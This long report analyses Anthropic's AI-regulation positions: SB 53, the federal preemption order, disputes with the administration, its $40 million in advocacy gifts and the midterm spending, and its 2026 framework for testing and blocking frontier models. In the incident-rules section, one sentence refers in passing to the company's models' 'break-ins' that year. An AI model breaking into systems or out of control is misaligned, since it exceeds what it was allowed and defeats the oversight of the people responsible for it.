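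This version of the capture charge is stronger than the one from October 2025. SB 53 has no approval process, but by August 2026 Anthropic had asked governments for a way to slow or block dangerous models. Waiting for approval is especially hard on a young company with one product and limited cash. In Stigler's example, an agency with the power to grant permission kept new airlines out of the market for decades.

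Amodei answered that regulation is "complicated" and that everything depends on its contents. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, such as exemptions for those with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. His description is accurate for SB 53, and the changes he proposed to SB 1047 also included a training-cost threshold. But an exemption for less capable models would not help a small company that builds a very capable one, and people concerned about regulatory capture should worry most about that case.

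Kahn mostly sided with Amodei and noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food safety rules. Regulation and competition can coexist, as the example shows, but opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Amodei acknowledged that the cost of computing power already tends to concentrate the industry. If so, SB 53's modest paperwork adds almost nothing to the barrier newcomers face, though a long approval queue could add a great deal.

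Baker's other complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's. He thought Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI, fueling opposition to data centers and making business harder for AI companies. If he is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic's business too. Anthropic could still gain an advantage if they hurt its rivals more, but Sacks would need evidence that they do.

### The December 2025 executive order

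On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that turned much of the complaint about state laws into policy. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and argues that 50 separate regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The order directs federal officials to put pressure on the states, but does not itself cancel any state law.

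- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Federal agencies would consider making other grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or agreeing not to enforce them.
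- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law on deceptive practices displaces state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.
- Sacks and the president's science adviser would draft a law to preempt conflicting state rules.

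Sacks's office had a role in each of these steps. Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of stirring up state regulation, now advised on which state laws the government should challenge.

The order names only Colorado's law, but it directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The proposed federal legislation would not override state rules on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. Catastrophic risk is not on that list, although officials may add topics.

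Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected the plan to face legal hurdles and called its full impact uncertain. Whatever the courts decide, the instruction to the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation, because Amodei had proposed roughly the same thing in June. If disclosure rules were only a way to entrench Anthropic, it would make little sense for the administration to consider one of its own, unless it wanted a weak standard mainly to displace state laws.

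### The separate dispute over how the government may use Claude

The administration had other grievances with Anthropic besides regulation. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on September 17 that the company had declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. Two senior officials told Albergotti that Anthropic's refusal to allow some law enforcement uses had deepened hostility to the company. The article appeared nine days after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the officials were complaining about Anthropic's own terms of use.

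In February 2026 the argument over permitted uses became an open conflict with the Defense Department. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced the background to the previous autumn, citing Sacks's accusation and a report that Anthropic had raised ethical objections to uses such as surveillance. Anthropic had been the first AI company to work inside the government's classified systems, so it could lose a lot of business.

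Anything Anthropic lost in that dispute should not count as a loss from supporting regulation. A supplier that restricts how a customer uses its product is enforcing its own policy, not a binding rule on developers. Anthropic was resisting the government's wishes in that dispute, whereas in California it was supporting government regulation. The refusal may be good evidence that the company takes its principles seriously, since it put revenue at risk. But a company can hold firm views about surveillance and still want frontier safety laws for selfish reasons.

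The two disputes probably affected each other. Officials who already regarded Anthropic as a political opponent had less reason to compromise over a contract. Nobody outside the government can say how much of the later conflict came from SB 53, but it is safest to assume that only a small part did.

### Was hostility a price worth noticing?

Official hostility makes Anthropic's endorsement a costly signal of conviction only if the endorsement caused a real loss and Anthropic saw that loss coming.

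Axios noted that AI companies have much to lose if they fall out of favor with the government, including contracts and influence over policy. But Anthropic's known losses in 2025 were small. In October it still had its agreement with the Defense Department, and Sacks said the White House had just approved Claude for government use. Losing the whole agreement would have cost Anthropic about $100 million a year, or 1.4% of its annualized revenue at the time.

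The value of influence is harder to estimate. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that Amodei met administration officials in early December to repair relations, so Anthropic clearly cared about its influence. Trump signed the order against state AI laws a week later.

Anthropic could have foreseen that the White House would not welcome another disagreement. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that frustration with the company had been "building for months" before Sacks's post. According to Nolan, Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium in June, criticized the administration over chip exports to China and once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

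But the same history also means that Anthropic had less to lose by endorsing SB 53. If officials already disliked the company, the endorsement could make them dislike it only a little more. Sacks attacked Anthropic five weeks after the endorsement, in response to Clark's essay. Much of the hostility would probably have existed without SB 53.

The greater harms Anthropic suffered later are even weaker evidence of why it endorsed the bill in September 2025. For example, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the administration placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls in June 2026. A harm is evidence of a company's motive only if the company took it into account when it acted, and it is hard to believe that Anthropic predicted export controls when it endorsed a California disclosure bill.

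The invented numbers used earlier give a rough idea of how much the hostility matters. They assumed that a sincere firm would endorse SB 53 with probability 90% and a strategic firm with probability 60%, so an endorsement raised a doubter's confidence in the firm's sincerity from 50% to 60%. Suppose the prospect of angering the White House would have deterred a quarter of the strategic firms that would otherwise have endorsed the bill, but none of the sincere ones. The probabilities become 90% and 45%, the odds of sincerity become 2 to 1, and the doubter's confidence rises to about 67%. The endorsement is then meaningfully stronger evidence of sincerity, though this rests on the generous assumption that a strategic firm would have taken the threat seriously.

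Anthropic's behavior after the attack also deserves some weight, because by then the company knew that officials were angry. Amodei was eager to please in his statement, but he defended SB 53 and the company's opposition to the moratorium. Still, Newsom had already signed the bill, so disowning it would have gained Anthropic little and made it look unreliable to everyone else.

The conflict may even have helped Anthropic's business. Some customers, especially abroad or in Democratic states, might trust a company more for standing up to the administration, and some researchers might prefer to work there. There is little evidence for or against this. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to a reported $65 billion in August 2026, but Kahn cites demand for its AI coding tools as a main reason, and any effect on hiring is even harder to isolate. The growth does show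 that customers kept buying Claude despite the administration's hostility. A strategic firm that had foreseen this would have had little to fear from endorsing the bill.

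## Anthropic's political money and the 2026 midterm elections

Endorsing SB 53 cost Anthropic almost no money. In 2026 the company also began funding advocacy, giving $20 million to Public First Action on February 12 and another $20 million on July 21. Many journalists mistakenly thought the February gift was for election spending, but Anthropic had barred the group from using it on elections.

### A non-profit and its three super PACs

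Two former members of Congress, the Utah Republican Chris Stewart and the Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. When Anthropic announced the February gift, it listed the policies the group would support:

- transparency rules for frontier developers;
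- a federal framework for AI, and no preemption of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The non-profit has three allied super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. The third, Public First, buys no ads and passes most of its money to the other two.

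A 501(c)(4) non-profit may give money to a super PAC, which must name the non-profit as a donor but doesn't have to name the people who funded it. The news outlet Transformer runs a tracker based on federal filings. Three of its pages, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and *Public First* (2026), show that Public First Action had given the three committees about $24.3 million by September 30. That was 82% of what the committees had raised, excluding transfers among them.

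### What Anthropic's money could not pay for

After the February gift, Bloomberg, the Washington Post and many other outlets assumed that Anthropic was funding the super PACs. The mistake was understandable, because Anthropic mentioned no restriction on the gift in its announcement. It also complained there of the "vast resources" going to political organizations on the other side and said that Public First Action was working to fill the gap.

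In April, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed this only when asked whether the gift complied with the law on government contractors. In July, Anthropic described the condition more broadly, writing that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

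Transformer argued that the earlier silence had helped Public First Action by letting it look like a match for its rich opponents, which may have attracted donors and reassured politicians. Transformer concluded that the group might be a "paper tiger". This turned out to be wrong, because the group found plenty of other money. But Anthropic let a convenient error stand for two months, even though it wants developers to be more transparent.

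### The ban on contributions by federal contractors

Federal law probably required the restriction. The Federal Election Commission's *Federal government contractors* (2024) explains that a company with a federal contract may not give money to a candidate, a party or a political committee, including a super PAC, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use". The ban runs from the start of contract negotiations until the work is finished or negotiations end.

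The ban is meant to stop companies from buying government contracts with campaign money. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* notes that the ban remained in force after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let other corporations spend freely on elections.

The ban almost certainly applied to Anthropic in February because of its agreement with the Defense Department. Anthropic could lawfully give to a 501(c)(4) for public education, but a gift for campaign ads would probably have been illegal. The restriction is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic disapproves of corporate election spending. However, the federal ban doesn't cover state and local races, so the condition Anthropic described in July goes further than the ban requires.

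The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, says the commission generally enforces the ban but relies on outsiders to search campaign reports for violations. The AI search company Perplexity, also a government contractor, gave $100,000 to the main industry super PAC through a technically separate entity, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

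### How restricted money can still help a campaign

Anthropic's gifts could have increased election spending even if none of the money was spent on elections. Suppose a group has $60 million from other donors and plans to split it evenly between education and elections. If Anthropic gives it $20 million for education only, the group can move $20 million of the other donors' money into elections and still spend the planned $30 million on education.

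Tax law also bars a 501(c)(4) from making elections its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that elections must account for less than half of its spending. Each dollar the group spends on education therefore allows it to spend almost another dollar on elections. If Public First Action spent all of Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could spend nearly $40 million from other donors on campaigns, well above the $24.3 million it had given its super PACs by September.

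Some ads fall between education and campaigning. In one, Public First Action said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer noted that such an ad may not count as political activity for tax purposes because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. Anthropic's condition seems to rule out paying for an ad like that, but this depends on how the group interprets the condition.

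Anthropic did not buy election ads, but its money was connected to the 2026 midterm elections.

### Executives' and employees' own money

The contractor ban doesn't apply to personal donations by a contractor's officers and employees. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic researcher, gave $999,900. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, gave $400,000, plus $100,000 to each of the other two super PACs. In all, six people at Anthropic gave about $3.15 million of the $4.91 million that Public First had raised by September 30.

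| Channel | Whose money | Amount | May it support federal candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million | No |
| Public First super PAC | Amodei | $1 million | Yes |
| Public First super PAC | Five other Anthropic employees | About $2.15 million | Yes |
| AnthroPAC | Employees | $403,937 by October 14 | Yes |

Anthropic registered a political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, and employees rather than the company fund it, through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Federal law allows contractors to set up and run such committees. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) shows that the committee had given candidates only $198,250, about 0.5% of what the company gave Public First Action.

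Employees also gave directly to candidates. Transformer's tracker page *Anthropic* lists $263,000 for Alex Bores in New York, $202,199 for Scott Wiener in California and $191,863 for Manny Rutinel in Colorado. All three had worked on state AI laws. According to the page, employees' gifts to AI-related political causes total $5.29 million, including Amodei's.

A large personal gift is better evidence of conviction than a company gift of the same size. A researcher who gave $1 million to help pass an AI law that would raise Anthropic's profits would almost certainly lose money, because the benefit would be spread across all the company's shareholders. The argument is weaker for Amodei, who has a larger stake in the company. The same argument applies to people on the other side, who may sincerely believe that heavy regulation would do harm.

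### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future, the largest industry network, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. These gifts make up nearly all of the $75.98 million that the network's main committee had reported by October 14.

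The Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. If Amodei's $1 million isn't Anthropic's money, the Brockmans' $25 million isn't OpenAI's. But OpenAI was involved in other ways. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found the network.

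Many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's giving after the network helped defeat Bores, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Another major donor, the investor Ron Conway, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter.

Meta is the clearest case of a frontier developer spending company money to promote light regulation. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, lists Meta-funded committees in Texas, Illinois and California, and a broader one called American Tech Excellence. It attributes $45 million to American Tech Excellence and $20 million to the California committee, but had counted only $1.9 million of Meta spending on candidates by June 22.

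Anthropic put $40 million of company money into advocacy for AI rules, and Meta put at least $65 million of its own into committees that favor light regulation. OpenAI has no disclosed company gift to either side.

### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him, or 81% of its reported campaign spending in the 2026 elections. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in that quarter.

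Anthropic employees also gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a separate super PAC backing Bores. A government accountability group said Dream NYC's close ties to his campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future removed its main target but didn't get a friendlier congressman. It may still have frightened other legislators, which was a large part of its aim. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that made examples of its critics in 2024.

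If industry spending against candidates who favor regulation was meant as a deterrent, it partly backfired. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported at the end of June that $20 million of the total had arrived in the previous ten days. The group's organizers attributed the surge to anger at the industry spending.

### Why the win rates mislead

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won in November, compared with 41 of the 48 Leading the Future backed, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. The industry's network seems to have done much better, with a win rate of 85% compared with Public First's 59%.

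Most of the difference comes from which races each network entered. A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) breaks down the record of Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

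Leading the Future's record is similar. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) found that the group picked three competitive general-election races and lost them all. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where its allies spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

Public First's Democratic candidates won and most of its Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. In Florida, its Republican candidate, Scott Singer, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary. The national swing was so strong that the results can't show how many votes either network's money won.

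Some winning candidates also supported policies that their donors opposed. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. It spent another $200,000 on Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Both networks had largely withdrawn from close contests by the autumn. Sledge's analysis of federal records, published days before the election, found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had realized how unpopular AI had become. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, a result that may influence politicians more than either network's spending.

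Leading the Future can get much of what it wants without a majority because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Public First has to help win those votes, and its opponents can block a bill by keeping 41 senators from supporting it.

### The groups' totals and the federal filings

Both networks' headline numbers are much larger than the sums in federal records.

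| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Money it claimed to have | More than $80 million raised by the end of June | $140 million committed |
| Receipts in federal filings | About $29.7 million, three super PACs, to September 30 | $75.98 million, main committee, to October 14 |
| Total spending reported after the election | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
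| Campaign spending in federal filings | About $26.4 million, by December 1 | $28.4 million, by mid-October |

Some of the gaps have simple explanations. Donors such as Brockman can change their minds after committing money. A non-profit's income doesn't appear in the super PACs' filings until the non-profit passes the money on. Transfers can also inflate the totals, because adding them to what the recipients later spend counts the same money twice. Libnanews' *Élections américaines* found that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by October 14, but that $47 million of this went to other committees.

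The $37 million gap between Public First's own total and its super PACs' reported spending is harder to explain. Some of it went to other groups, including $3 million in October for a super PAC supporting Wiener. Some probably paid for the non-profit's own ads. The Federal Election Commission's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* lists the non-profit as a filer of "electioneering communications", which are broadcast ads that mention a federal candidate shortly before an election. Issue ads outside that period don't have to be reported to the commission.

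Judging by the group's own figures, issue ads were probably a large part of the total. If the group had raised $80 million by the end of June and Anthropic then added $20 million, $63 million would be well over half of its money. Unless it raised much more later, some of the $63 million must have paid for things that don't legally count as election activity, or the group would be close to breaking the tax rule. Anthropic's money could have paid for some of those things without breaking that rule or the contractor ban.

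Super PACs report large ad purchases within a day or two but name their donors only periodically. On December 2, Transformer's tracker still showed donations to the Public First committees only up to September 30. The reports due on December 3 should show who gave to the super PACs in the last weeks of the campaign. They will not list donors to Public First Action, so they cannot show how much of the network's money came from Anthropic's competitors, its employees or anyone else.

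### Scott Wiener's election

Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California with help from Public First, a group Anthropic funds. Anthropic had helped shape both bills, and its employees gave to his campaign. The cynical reading is that Anthropic's allies rewarded a legislator for passing a law the company liked. Other legislators may conclude that working with Anthropic on a bill helps their careers.

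On the other reading, people who worry about AI supported Wiener because he has done more about it than any other politician. A company that wanted an ally who would go easy on it would be unlikely to choose him, since his SB 1047 went further than Anthropic wanted. He is likely to propose rules in Congress that Anthropic finds expensive.

Public First's other choices support the second reading. It also backed Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, which offers Anthropic no obvious advantage. NDTV Profit names another of its candidates, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. These look like candidates that people concerned about AI risks would choose. But both readings could be true, and Wiener has reason to be grateful to Anthropic's employees whatever their motives.

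### Do the gifts refute the claim about money?

Anthropic paid for advocacy in favor of binding rules, so the part of the reluctance claim about money is false if it is meant to cover every developer. This holds despite the restriction on the gifts, because the claim is about advocacy, which the restriction allows.

A defender of the claim could point out that it is about specific rules, while Public First Action supports kinds of rules more than particular bills. Part of the group's agenda also places no duty on US developers. Export controls on chips, for example, mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Neither organization has published a breakdown of how the $40 million was spent. Still, a campaign against preemption protects existing laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are binding and specific.

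As a costly signal, $40 million is less impressive than it sounds. An unnamed source put Anthropic's revenue at over $65 billion a year as of the end of July 2026:

$40 million / $65 billion ≈ 0.06%

That is about five and a half hours of revenue. The February gift was a larger sacrifice when Anthropic made it, since $20 million was about 0.2% of its $9 billion annual revenue rate at the end of 2025. Comparisons with revenue understate the burden because revenue isn't profit, but a firm acting strategically to improve its reputation could easily have afforded both gifts.

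If $40 million is trivial for Anthropic, it would also be trivial for Google or Meta. That makes it more significant that neither has disclosed a gift to a group like Public First Action. The claim about money still describes the industry's general tendency, with Anthropic as a large exception.

Anthropic had also given only $20 million of the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June. Other donors, most of them anonymous, had given about $60 million. The named donors to the allied super PACs include Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind, who gave $250,000. A researcher at Meta's AI lab gave $50,000 to each of the two party-aligned committees.

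Other groups campaigned for regulation without depending on Anthropic's corporate money. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organization, spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more AI regulation. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI workers and teachers' unions. The shortage of money for AI safety advocacy looked severe in 2025 but had eased considerably by the election, with little help from developers other than Anthropic.

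### What a developer's money does to an advocacy group

By Public First Action's figures, Anthropic's share of its funding was about a quarter in June and at most 40% after the July gift. These figures contradict Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in White's own tracker, which describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. A group could survive losing a donor of that size, but it would have to make painful cuts, and Anthropic, which has given twice in five months, might give again. Public First Action therefore has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic even if Anthropic never asks for anything.

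Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington adopted a comprehensive federal approach, which is nearly Anthropic's view. The similarity could be a sign of influence, but donors also tend to choose groups they already agree with.

The network's support for Bores is some evidence that it is independent of Anthropic. Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticized the RAISE Act, yet the network spent far more on supporting Bores, who co-wrote the act, than on anything else. A public fight with Anthropic over a bill the company opposed would be stronger evidence.

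The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's money as part of more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that spending on this scale drowns out ordinary voters. Treating the donors as one bloc obscures the fact that they were paying for opposite policies. But the objection is still serious, because a company that funds the campaign for its own regulation has some say over which dangers the public hears about and which remedies seem reasonable. For example, a group paid by Anthropic may talk more about biological weapons than about whether Anthropic should be building such powerful models at all.

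Undisclosed donors make these worries harder to resolve. Transformer pointed out that by April, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors it would not name, while campaigning for transparency at AI companies. Cohen told Transformer that this use of a non-profit "seems pretty standard", and it is in American politics. But Leading the Future's super PAC discloses its donors, so voters can see more easily who funded the campaign against Bores than who funded the one to elect him.

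## Anthropic's call for power to block unsafe models

Until mid-2026, the AI safety laws that Anthropic endorsed were about disclosure. On June 10 it asked for much more, including a government power to keep dangerous models off the market. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained why he had changed his mind, and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) described the rules the company wanted, mainly from Congress.

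### From disclosure to control

Amodei's explanation is mostly about timing. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might help people make biological weapons or escape its developers' control, but nobody knew exactly how these dangers would appear or how to test for them. A detailed law written then could easily have missed the main risks. He said Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy, where requirements that matter very little can take 95% of the compliance effort. Transparency laws were supposed to produce the evidence for more precise rules later.

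He thought the evidence now existed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released earlier in the year, was so good at finding software flaws that he believed such models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

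This account fits the timetable he gave Newsom in 2024. But his history of Anthropic's support for transparency laws is slightly oversimplified, because he listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass without mentioning that Jack Clark had criticized the bill in 2025.

Anthropic may also have had a strategic motive. Amodei noted a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI, and a company that expects to be regulated may prefer to propose the rules itself. But such a company would normally ask for only slightly more than politicians were about to impose, and Anthropic asked for far more than the White House had settled for eight days earlier.

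Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the framework and a companion plan on job losses, and the second $20 million gift to Public First Action came six weeks later. He also thanked Brad Carson, the group's head, for commenting on a draft of the essay. The donor and the group were evidently working closely together, so it is harder to treat the group's support for the same policies as independent.

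### What the framework would require

The rules would apply only to developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. A developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover heavily funded companies with few customers, which escape most duties under SB 53.

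Anthropic listed four risks for developers to test: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. Compared with SB 53, the list adds the last of these and omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Duty | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | Added burden on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow one | The same, plus a named responsible officer and yearly certification | Small |
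| Model documentation | Report at each release | System card for models that are more capable or less protected | Very small |
| Risk reports | Confidential summaries on internal models, normally every three months | Public report on all four risks at least every six months | Moderate |
| Outside evaluation | Disclose how far evaluators took part | Hire an independent evaluator, who publishes a review | Large |
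| Security | Describe how model weights are protected | Run a full security program, attack it in tests and report the results | Moderate |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 15 days | Small |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees in certain safety roles | Protects employees and contractors | Small |
| Fines | At most $1 million per violation | Rise with repeat violations and with global revenue | Large |
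| Power to stop a release | None | Several options | Potentially very large |

The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and be free to publish criticism as long as it left out confidential details. Anthropic also worried about "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random.

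Anthropic did not specify how large the fines should be. If legislators capped them at 1% of global revenue, for example, a company with $65 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $650 million, 650 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A fine that large could deter a company from skipping a safety test.

Legislators cut independent audits, larger fines and protection for contractors from SB 53, and in September 2025 Anthropic did not ask them to restore any of the three. Nine months later, it asked for all three in its framework. In 2024 it had even wanted contractors excluded from SB 1047's whistleblower protections. The framework is therefore a real change of position, and it counts against the suspicion that Anthropic would only support rules that match what it already does.

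The incident rules are the weakest part of Anthropic's proposal. They copy most of SB 53's definition of an incident, but they would count any theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. Companies would still have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report its models' break-ins that year under its own proposal either.

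### How the government would block a model

Anthropic was much less definite about blocking than about testing. It recommended most of the duties in the table outright, but offered only "possible approaches" to the power to block or deter releases. In the main one, a government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not published the required reports or evaluation.
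2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency, which might have to go to court for any remedy and might be allowed to act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

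If legislators adopted that last restriction, an agency convinced that a model was dangerous could do nothing as long as the paperwork was complete and the evaluator disagreed. The evaluator would become the most important person in the system, yet the proposals for keeping evaluators honest, such as random assignment and pooled funding, are also optional.

The framework is also milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, whereas the framework would require a developer to hire an evaluator "regularly" but not to wait for approval before each release. David Sacks later complained that Amodei wanted developers to wait for permission to release AI models, which is a fair criticism of the essay but not of the framework's main option.

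Anthropic suggested that lawmakers could start with a "lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice later. A legislature could therefore choose fines alone, give the agency no power to block models, and still follow the framework. There are decent reasons for this flexibility, since regulators have little experience with frontier models and a badly designed blocking power could be abused, but it also means Anthropic didn't commit to the version that would hurt it most.

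This report ranks the framework as stronger support than a general call for regulation, because it contains thresholds, deadlines and detailed duties. It ranks as weaker support than endorsing a bill, because Anthropic did not name the agency and nobody had to vote on the framework.

### The preemption clause

Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the strictest measures in the framework. Even then, the federal law should override state rules only on the subjects Congress chose to take over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and courts should decide doubtful cases in favor of the states. A developer that complied with the federal law could still be sued under other state laws.

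This clause is some of the best evidence against the strategic reading. A firm that supports moderate regulation to avoid something worse wants a bargain in which it accepts a federal rule and states lose the power to go further. OpenAI asked California for a similar deal in 2025, when it proposed that companies with federal agreements count as complying with state rules. Anthropic's clause gives up most of that benefit, because a developer would take on the federal duties and still face state lawsuits.

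Still, the clause put little burden on Anthropic at the time. Congress was not about to pass a strong federal law, so the practical effect was to keep the existing state laws, which Anthropic already found easy to follow. The clause is also vague, because if the power to block models is optional, it isn't clear whether a federal law without it would be strong enough to justify preemption.

Anthropic has stuck to the position, at least in public. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei opposed broad preemption again in November and presented five elements of a good law as a minimum that legislators should feel free to exceed. A better test will come if Congress proposes a moderately strict law that overrides state laws and Anthropic must decide whether to oppose it.

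### The voluntary review of June 2

President Trump had signed his own plan for reviewing frontier models on June 2. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

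A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models.

The order and Anthropic's framework both include early testing but have little else in common. The order covers only cyber risks, keeps its benchmarks secret and imposes no penalty on companies that decline to take part. It invites what this report calls voluntary commitments, whereas Anthropic asked for binding rules.

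Anthropic also later said that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. Amodei thanked the administration for an incremental step and asked it to go further. If the company had only wanted to look responsible, it could have joined the voluntary scheme without asking for more.

### The restriction of Mythos and Fable

On June 9, the day before the essay appeared, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defending computer systems.

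At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to let any foreign national use either model without a license, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

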